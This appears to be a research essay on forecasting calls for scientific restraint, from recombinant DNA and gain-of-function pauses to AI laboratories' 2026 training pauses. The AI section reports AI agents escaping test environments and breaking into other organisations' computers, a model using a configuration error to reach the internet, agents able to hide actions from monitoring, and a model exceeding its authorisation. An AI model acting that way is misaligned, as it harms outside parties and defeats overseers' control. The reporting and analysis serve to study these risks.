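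Before the trigger, an observer could hardly have predicted when scientists would call for restraint. Three years passed between Pollack's telephone call and Berg's published request, and 32 years between the 1992 letter on mirror life and the 2024 call for restraint.

Once a trigger had occurred, the date became much easier to predict. The flu researchers announced their pause a month after the government's request to the journals. The Cambridge Working Group issued its statement within weeks of the anthrax accident, and the funding pause came three months later. Lander's group published fifteen weeks after the news of the twins. People who think an experiment is dangerous, and know that others are about to do it, have little reason to wait. After a trigger, the date was also easier to predict than whether a call for restraint would come at all. In the winter of 1973–74, an insider who gave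 a call a 40% chance could have been much surer that any call would come before the autumn. The first half of the hypothesis therefore holds only until the trigger.

Outsiders often did not know that a trigger had occurred. Laboratories asked Cohen privately for his plasmid, so only insiders had reason to raise their estimates that winter. Insiders had a similar advantage on germline editing in October 2018, but it disappeared when journalists reported the births. In 2012 only the organisers and their confidants had good reason to expect a pause. The accidents of 2014 were public from the start, so virologists had almost no advantage over newspaper readers.

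### Form, compliance and duration

The form of restraint was hard to predict in three of the four cases. In October 1973, most of the evidence suggested that a committee would issue guidelines. In late 2011, the flu researchers believed their experiments were safe, which made a voluntary pause look unlikely. In July 2014, an outsider could have been nearly certain of an official review and still have given a funding pause only a 6% chance. By September, only officials were much better placed to predict the pause.

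In the germline case, anyone who asked in December 2018 which bodies could act alone had reason to expect new rules in China and no joint moratorium. The same question would have been less useful in 2014, because the US government could have ordered a review, issued guidelines or withheld money without anyone else's consent.

When a few people controlled the work or the money, as in 2012 and 2014, outsiders could predict compliance about as well as insiders from the day of the announcement. In 1974, the best evidence that scientists would comply was who had signed the request and how narrow it was, which insiders knew by May and outsiders learned only in July. For germline editing, outsiders could reasonably have expected most scientists to comply and someone eventually to break the norm, but only insiders knew that He Jiankui had already broken it.

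The hypothesis does worst on duration. Anyone who read the July 1974 letter knew that its signatories wanted a conference early the next year, and the pause ended at that conference. The later pauses overran, but in a fairly regular way. A forecaster who multiplied the official figure by four would have predicted 8 months for the 2012 pause, 36 for the 2014 pause and 16 for the policy that President Trump ordered in 2025, which took more than 14. That rule was derived in hindsight from three episodes in one field. Even without it, though, an observer could have expected delay when a pause could end only after a government had agreed on new rules. On the day the 2012 pause began, Osterholm expected it to overrun. Insiders had no clear advantage in predicting duration, and the officials who wrote the timetables were too optimistic.

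It was harder to predict how long replacement rules would last, since even the Asilomar organisers foresaw that theirs would loosen but not when.

### Loke's survey and its five factors

Four cases can't show how typical they are. In 2021 Loke published a wider search for cases in which scientists or companies had tried to govern a risky technology themselves. Loke found 20 leads through web searches, the academic literature and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. Loke spent one to two hours on each and scored it 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private actors had led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. Harm to third parties counted half as much as the other two.

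Seven leads looked similar enough to AI development, which was Loke's interest. Loke dropped one, the creation of an American aviation law, for lack of information. That left the fission secrecy of 1939–40, Asilomar, nanotechnology, and efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists and the makers of synthetic DNA. Comparing these six suggested five factors that favour self-governance:

1. People can readily see the risk.
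2. The government seems likely to step in if nobody else acts.
3. The field or industry is small.
4. Gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers, support the effort.
5. Eminent scientists support it.

The synthetic DNA industry shows how a small number of producers and pressure from powerful customers can combine. Four companies held 80% of the market, and large drug companies pressed them to screen orders and buyers.

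Loke called the ratings highly subjective and found it hard to tell how much each factor mattered. A deeper problem is that all six cases involved an attempt at self-governance. Comparing them may suggest why some attempts went better than others, but it can't show what makes an attempt more likely, which was Loke's question. And because Loke drew the factors partly from Asilomar, the recombinant DNA case would fit the factors even if they predicted nothing. The 2012 and 2014 pauses and the germline case make a fairer test, although anyone rating them now knows how they ended.

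| Factor | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Bird flu, 2012 | Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Germline editing, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible risk | Medium | High | High | High |
| Threat of government action | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Small field | High | High | High | Low |
| Support from gatekeepers | High | High | High, from the funder | Medium |
| Support from eminent scientists | High | High | Divided | Divided |
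| Did the field or governments agree to a new stop? | Yes | Yes | No; the funder imposed one | No |

These cases don't support Loke's main conclusion that self-governance is more likely when risks are somewhat prominent. The 1974 moratorium followed no accident or illness, and most of the profession had not expected it. The accidents of 2014 and the births of 2018 were far more dramatic, yet neither led to an agreed stop. Both prompted calls for one, so a visible risk may help to produce a call without producing agreement.

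The threat of government action was also weak in April 1974. It grew later, and by the time of the Asilomar conference the wish to avoid legislation had become a strong motive. A forecaster who waited for that threat before predicting self-restraint would have predicted the conference but not the moratorium.

Of the five factors, support from eminent scientists matches the outcomes best. Leading scientists asked for restraint together in 1974 and 2012, but disagreed in public in 2014 and 2019. With five factors and only four cases, this match is weak evidence. If a coin toss decided whether each factor was present in each case, the chance that at least one factor would match all four outcomes is 1 − (15/16)^5, or about 28%. Support from eminent scientists is also nearly part of the outcome, because a voluntary stop consists largely of leading scientists agreeing to stop. It helps a forecaster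 only when agreement or disagreement shows early, as it did in the summer of 2014, when Scientists for Science answered the Cambridge group within weeks.

### Maas's list of technologies people did not pursue

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. For centuries people in England neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

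Few of these examples resemble the 1974 moratorium. Most involve a government's choice, a lack of money or a misunderstanding, and scientists seldom asked their colleagues to stop. The examples are more relevant to a funding pause. Maas rated the strength of restraint subjectively and said many cases needed further analysis. Motives are especially hard to establish. He attributed the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as plausible a cause.

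Maas argued that people underestimate how often restraint occurs, because an unbuilt technology leaves few traces and later observers assume it would never have worked. Berg's private halt of 1971 supports this, since historians might never have written about it if the moratorium had not followed. But worries that led to no restraint also leave few traces, and counting them would make restraint look rarer. Maas's list also doesn't include the total number of technologies people considered, and 160 cases would be 16% of 1,000 technologies but 0.16% of 100,000.

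### A forecast as of October 1973

An observer without a reliable base rate can still work out how much the evidence should change an estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that in 1% of episodes in which scientists seriously worry about their own work, somebody publicly calls for a stop within a year. The odds of a call are then 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears in episodes that lead to a call than in those that do not.

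By October 1973 an outsider could have read Singer and Söll's letter. If a published letter of concern appears in 40% of the episodes that lead to a call and in 10% of the others, its likelihood ratio is 4. The outsider could also have expected the Academy to appoint the committee that the letter requested. Treating that committee as already sitting is generous, since it did not meet until April. Suppose that, among episodes with a published letter, a committee sits in 60% of those that lead to a call and 30% of the rest. Its likelihood ratio is then 2, and the odds become

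(1/99) × 4 × 2 = 8/99,

which is a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%.

The committee's ratio has to take the letter into account, because the letter called for the committee. An observer who treated the two as independent signs, each with a ratio of 4, would count some of the evidence twice and get 14%.

An insider could add that Berg was the likely chair and had once halted his own experiment. Berg also hoped that a committee would calm people's worries, which is evidence against restraint. If this evidence, taken together, triples the odds, the insider's estimate is 24/123, or about 20%. The table shows how these results change with the base rate.

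| Assumed base rate | After the letter | After the letter and committee | Insider who also knew about Berg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 4% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 17% | 30% | 56% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% | 73% |

When the probabilities are small, the final estimate is nearly proportional to the base rate. Two observers who agreed completely about the letter, the committee and Berg could therefore reach different estimates, 5% from a base rate of 0.2% and 56% from a base rate of 5%.

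History does little to settle which of them was right. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), a post its author described as very lightly researched, counted at least two occasions on which scientists had called for a moratorium on their research pending a meeting. The base rate depends on how often serious worries arise, which nobody has counted. If they arise once a year across all of science, two calls in about 40 years imply a rate of 5%. If they arise ten times a year, the rate is 0.5%. The observer of October 1973 had even less to go on, because one of the counted cases is the recombinant DNA moratorium itself, which had not yet happened.

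The public evidence would have raised an outsider's estimate from a base rate of 1% to between 7% and 8%. An outsider could have foreseen the call in the sense of taking the possibility more seriously than before, but would still have been right to think it very unlikely.

### Whether scientists hid their worries

The recombinant DNA case fits poorly with the alternative explanation from Kuran's theory, that outsiders might have missed the signs because worried scientists hid their views. Pollack, Mertz and the participants in the Gordon Conference all voiced their worries to colleagues. Outsiders knew little before the letter because reporters did not attend the meetings. A journalist who had asked the right biologist in 1972 would probably have received an honest answer.

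The flu researchers also stated their opinions openly. In 2012 they paused their work while stating in print that it was safe, and in 2014 both sides issued public statements. Several people who knew of He Jiankui's plans told him they disapproved, which matched the prevailing public view. They concealed what they knew about his experiment, and such secrecy can also surprise outsiders, but it isn't preference falsification.

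Concealed worry is hard to rule out, since people who hide it well leave no evidence. Kuran's account, in which people reveal what they had concealed once a regime falls and speaking becomes safe, suggests a partial test. If many biologists had secretly feared recombinant DNA, some should have said after July 1974 that they had been alarmed for years. The private views that emerged later, including Cohen's, were mostly sceptical of the restrictions, although the technique's safety record may have made scepticism easier to admit.

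He Jiankui is the clearest example of preference falsification in these cases, because he publicly condemned such experiments only weeks before he was ready to apply for permission to do one. Kuran's theory therefore doesn't explain well why calls for restraint surprised people. It is more useful as a warning that a field that appears united behind restraint may include people who don't intend to practice it.

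### Predicting norm change in the laboratory

Threshold theory is harder to test against the biology cases because there is no record of anyone measuring biologists' thresholds. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested the theory in a laboratory, where they could control the incentives that determine thresholds, in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the following year.

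The experiment involved 1,020 students in San Diego, divided into 54 groups called societies. It had nine versions, with six societies in each. A society normally had 20 members, who met in random pairs over many rounds and chose either blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. In each round, each person had some chance of switching to a preference for green, and eventually everyone would earn more if the whole society changed colour. Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which rose with the number of people choosing the other colour, so whoever abandoned blue first paid the most.

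In the model, a person who prefers green switches once the share of others who have switched reaches

f = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p.

Here b is the extra reward for choosing the preferred colour, p is the maximum penalty for a mismatch, and γ is the number of rounds by which the person expects switching now to speed up the change. A society reaches its tipping threshold, 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, when even people who expect to have no influence (γ = 0) have reason to switch.

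Small differences in this threshold have large effects on who goes first. At a tipping threshold of 43%, b/p is 0.14, and a person will go first only if they think it will save more than six rounds. At 30%, b/p is 0.4, and they need only think it will save more than one and a half. The experimenters estimated from their data that γ had a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ follows a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 1% of people who preferred green would go first at the higher threshold and about 55% at the lower one. In simulations with plausible values of γ, societies nearly always changed when the tipping threshold was below 35% and seldom changed when it was well above that.

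The results fitted this well. None of the six societies with a threshold of 43% abandoned blue, while all six did at 30% and five of six at 23%. In another version, the participants chose the penalties themselves and set them so high that the threshold averaged 40%. Only one of the six societies changed. The model was right about 23 of these 24 societies, which is the 96% accuracy reported in the abstract of the published version, *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*. The experimenters had estimated the model's parameters partly from the behaviour they were explaining, but when they fitted the model to half of the versions, it still predicted the others accurately.

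The remaining 30 societies are more instructive for a forecaster. All had a threshold of 43%, at which no society in the baseline version had changed, but each version added something that might alter people's expectations:

- Five of six societies changed after a poll in which members could state the colour they preferred.
- Four of six changed when the instructions described how preferences had shifted in other societies. (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary, counted ten changes across this version and the poll, not nine.)
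- Three of six changed when the society was smaller, and three of six when early switchers could win a reward.
- One of six changed when members saw one another's choices immediately. Quick feedback seems to have discouraged people by showing them how many others still chose blue.

According to the working paper, 16 of these 30 societies changed. Someone who knew the exact threshold and had seen only the baseline version would have been wrong about more than half of them. The model can fit this result if γ rose (by 345% in the case of the poll), but the experimenters inferred that rise from how people behaved rather than measuring it beforehand.

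The experimenters also knew things that no observer of a scientific field could know. They had set the rewards and penalties, so they could calculate b/p. An observer in 1973 could not have known what Cohen would lose by waiting a year or how severely colleagues would judge someone who carried on. The experimenters told participants how and how fast preferences would shift, which removed the main source of uncertainty in Kuran's theory. They knew who belonged to each society, and they could run each version six times. Even then, the 96% refers only to whether a society had abandoned blue by the last five rounds, not to how well the model predicted the round in which the change began.

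The same problem appears in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, which describes another laboratory game. The experimenters set the critical mass themselves and noted that real ones are difficult to predict. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* adds that people may fail to coordinate even when they share reasons to change, because moving early often puts them at a disadvantage.

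The poll does suggest that a forecaster could look for events that show scientists what their colleagues want, since people became more willing to change when they learned what others wanted. The biology cases include some events of this kind. Those present at the Gordon Conference learned from the vote that many colleagues shared their concern. In July 1974, everyone else learned from the list of signatories that Cohen and Boyer, who could most easily have gone ahead, had agreed to wait. The 2014 statement from Scientists for Science had the opposite effect, because it showed virologists that they would not be alone if they continued. Governments have understood the power of such information. According to a note in *Now out of Never*, communist Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on opinion polls carried a warning to researchers not to show it even to their friends.

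Threshold theory is consistent with much of this record. Compliance in 1974 appears to have been nearly complete, as the theory would predict once eleven prominent people had acted together. He Jiankui resembles Granovetter's lone rioter, since nobody is known to have followed him. But some distribution of thresholds would fit almost any outcome, so these cases do not confirm the theory. It also explains little about the 2014 funding pause, which a few officials decided. To forecast with it in 1973, someone would have had to ask biologists in confidence how many of their colleagues would need to stop before they did.

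## Restraint among AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, days before. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key actors. If companies could not agree on one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of products already on sale.

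More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count later passed 31,000. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. No leading laboratory announced a pause in the following six months. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

The letter's terms made a pause unlikely even among people who supported one. A company that agreed to stop only if every key actor stopped had, in Granovetter's terms, a threshold close to 100%, so one refusal would free all such companies to continue. The most famous signatories also had little or no frontier training to pause. A careful observer in March 2023 could have put the chance of an industry-wide pause within six months at 1% or 2%.

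The companies left open the possibility of slowing down later. The letter quoted an OpenAI statement that at "some point" the most advanced efforts might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories replied that this point had come. Three years later, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, still disagreed, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A promise to slow down at an unspecified later date gave forecasters almost no useful information, although by 2026 both companies were saying that the time had come.

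### Promises to stop, and their removal

Forecasters had more definite evidence from September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined levels of capability, such as being able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and set the safeguards each level required. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, jointly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

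These policies committed developers to pause if a future model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready, and each company judged for itself whether that had happened. A developer could comply without ever pausing, either by finishing the safeguards in time or by deciding that a model fell just short of the threshold. No pause under any of these policies became public before 2026.

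Anthropic removed its pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would keep what had worked over more than two years and make its decisions more open and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, requires published risk reports with outside review, and puts its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

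The headline summarized the policy fairly but was a poor forecast, since two companies stopped some of their training within six months. Neither was carrying out an earlier pledge, so studying the pledges would not have helped anyone predict when a pause would come.

Anthropic was still open to the idea of a collective stop in June 2026, when it published a report that discussed how laboratories might pause together. Fudan University's summary of the report stressed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop at the same time, and that others would have to be able to check that they had. Anthropic thought a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

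### What staff and chief executives asked for

In the summer of 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the worst of these, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement. The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories, although Nolan (2026) gave a higher number in her headline, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

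*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The employees who signed it did not ask anyone to stop. They thought the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

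The statement's signatories were more surprising than its request. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. He also hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The poll in the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues had much the same purpose as the statement.

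OpenAI endorsed the July statement as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that AI might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. So the statement was a joint call, but neither the employees nor their employers had committed to doing anything differently.

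Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the obstacle to restraint in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. OpenAI paused alone despite this incentive, probably because an incident of its own had changed what it stood to lose by carrying on.

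#### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like those in the summer's worst incident might be able to take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

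1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept to its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

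Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his call was milder than the 2023 letter's.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported Musk's view that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet. The executives agreed most widely on the word "pace",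 but each could decide what it required.

An attentive outsider could have expected something like the essay. Anthropic had written on 31 August that it would say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would help coordinate pacing (Fortune, 2026). Insiders at OpenAI knew more. Altman said afterwards that pacing had been a primary topic there in recent weeks (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

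Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It was the first joint commitment that year to include the president, but it was voluntary and not enforceable in court. The reported terms did not limit how fast a company could train its next model.

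### What the companies stopped

A company builds a large model in stages. In pretraining, the most expensive stage, it trains the model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it gives the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding, which is largely how models learn to write software or act as agents. Testing and release follow. A company can stop one stage and continue the others, so a reported "pause in training" may be a fairly small interruption.

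| Developer | What it halted | Start or announcement, 2026 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Announced 18 August | After two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks, and cyber evaluations by outside partners | Announced 31 August | After several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
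| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Shelved; a newer Astra was out by late November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January 2027 at the earliest |

Each of the five was a single company's decision about its own work. None depended on a rival doing the same, and no company announced that it was stopping because another had.

#### OpenAI's two pauses

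Altman said in late July that the summer's worst incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He may have meant the start of the two-week pause that the company described on 18 August. The pause was only partial. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report, noted that smaller training runs continued so that OpenAI could study the models' behaviour and test new safeguards. The company estimated that monitoring its most capable models would add about 20% to the computing power they used. That lasting burden may be more serious than the loss of two weeks.

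The second pause was wider. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks an outsider would have had reason to think the pause was still in force.

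OpenAI alone decided whether the work was safe to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

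According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said in a statement of 30 November that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". The company also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards. This is good evidence against a self-restraint norm, because a company that doesn't know what its rivals are doing can't be very confident that they will hold back.

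#### The shelved release

At the end of September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by Thanksgiving, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*, so customers waited weeks. The decision probably deserves less weight as evidence of restraint than the training pauses, since it concerned one product and companies in many industries hold back products that fail their tests.

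#### Anthropic's partial pauses and its six-week delay

Anthropic's first interruption, in August, affected only some of its training tasks and evaluations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than the ad hoc decisions to slow down that companies had made so far.

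The second was more unusual because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) called this a pause, but Amodei called it a delay, and in his essay he rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

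It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Those transfers may slow the company for longer than the delay lasts. But smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

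WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, cited a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If it kept up that speed but lost six full weeks of a year, it would still make 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8 times, the previous year's progress. Amodei instead compared Anthropic with its competitors, and six weeks matters more in that comparison because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, first sold to the public on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

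#### What spread from one company to another

The practice that spread most clearly was admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on 12 September, OpenAI did the same within hours, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the others. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were doing good things but had not given evaluators the full access an employee has, in order to protect trade secrets.

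This may be the beginning of a norm of inspection rather than restraint. An evaluator can report that a company has broken its promises, but by early December the companies had promised each other very little about what they would not train.

Pachocki offered a way to fill that gap in November. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) describes his proposal that leading laboratories agree on a level of general capability that no one would exceed until they could monitor their models well enough. He wanted to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces that actually come next, then

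perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ).

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and worse predictors would score higher. OpenAI reported about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models, so it must have used a different scale, possibly the exponent in the perplexity formula. A single number that every laboratory can compute would make a shared limit easier to write down. But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity does not track performance on the tasks people care about, and better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. He did not name a first threshold, and the laboratories had no binding agreement.

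On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In an essay published the same day, Amodei called instead for legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The two leading companies now agreed that somebody should set limits, but not on what the limits should be or who should set them.

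### Forecasts of a pause

On 10 October 2026, the prediction market Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) described this as far too high for investors to ignore and the idea as "fringe just months ago".

The announcement did not define a pause. Anthropic had already suspended some reinforcement learning tasks in August, and it postponed pretraining in November. Neither would qualify if the market counted only a halt that began in October and covered all training. The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November began in November, so it could not by itself have made the bet come true. Even a clear result would be weak evidence of whether 40% was a good estimate.

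The price is also of limited value because it dates from 10 October, after OpenAI had paused twice and Amodei had published his essay. It reflects what traders thought once those events had made a pause imaginable, so it cannot show that anyone foresaw the events themselves.

A few earlier writers had been less precise. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, a leak in the autumn of 2027 reveals that the leading company's AI has been working against its developers, and a committee of executives and officials decides to slow down. Similarly, evidence of misbehaving models came before the pauses in 2026. But the scenario gave no probability for the slowdown, which came more than a year later than the real pauses and involved the government.

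In late July 2026 the newsletter article *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* suggested that prediction markets might be showing early signs of a slowdown. Its author favoured faster progress and had been deeply sceptical that government would do much to delay it, because of political polarisation, competition with China and the economic rewards. His change of mind deserves some attention because it went against his own wishes. However, his doubts had been about government, and companies made the decisions that August and September.

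By 19 August an observer could already see a slowdown and did not need to forecast it. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He admitted the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI restarted its largest run nine days later.

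In September, Alberto guessed that the coordinated slowdown in Amodei's plan would not happen, given that Trump and Beijing both opposed it. He was right as of early December, although Anthropic's delay showed that one company could slow down without waiting for either government.

### The four questions in January and June 2026

The next table gives rough chances that each outcome would occur by the end of 2026. "Leading developers" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and an "insider" is a senior employee of one of them. Hindsight may have affected these figures, as in the earlier tables.

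| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Outsider, 1 January | Insider, 1 January | Outsider, 30 June | Insider, 30 June | Record by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 employees of leading developers publicly ask for a slowdown or the means to carry one out | 10% | 15% | 15% | 50% | Yes, in July |
| A leading developer announces that it halted major training for at least a week on safety grounds | 4% | 6% | 6% | 8% | Yes, in August |
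| A rival halts comparable training within three months, given a first halt | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | Partly |
| Two or more leading developers accept the same binding limit on training | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | None announced |
| The first halt lasts more than two months, given that one occurs | 20% | 15% | 20% | 10% | No |

In January the record offered little reason to expect any company to stop. The 2023 letter had failed. Several developers had promised to pause under certain conditions, but none was known to have done so. Amodei had said publicly that he did not advocate a pause and did not think one possible, with trillions of dollars of capital against it. Outsiders were nearly certain to call for a pause, as campaigners had for years, but the companies' own staff were less likely to, because they would be asking for a limit on their own work.

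The evidence by the end of June was mixed. Anthropic had dropped its pledge, which made a pause under a written policy less likely. But it had also published a report on how laboratories might pause together, and its models were doing more and more of its research. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a day to say hello, which could suggest that he was worried about speed. The essay and the report both gave reasons for acting together, and neither suggested that Anthropic was about to stop alone.

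Insiders had their clearest advantage in foreseeing the employees' statement. Gathering more than a thousand signatures at competing companies probably took weeks, so some employees likely knew by the end of June that a call was coming. The July incidents then made the statement's audience far more receptive than its organisers could have counted on.

Insiders could not have foreseen the first halt much better than anyone else. It followed an incident that surprised OpenAI itself, and on 30 June nobody could have known that the incident would happen in July. An insider might have known better how weak the companies' precautions were, which would justify a somewhat higher estimate for a serious incident during the year. But a company can respond to an incident by repairing the fault and carrying on instead of halting.

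In June, therefore, nobody could have predicted the month, but the response came soon after the trigger. Altman was speaking of a pause in training within about ten days of OpenAI's disclosure. By the beginning of August, a newspaper reader could have been almost sure that at least one leading company had stopped something, and could reasonably have estimated a 50% chance that a second would do the same by the end of the year.

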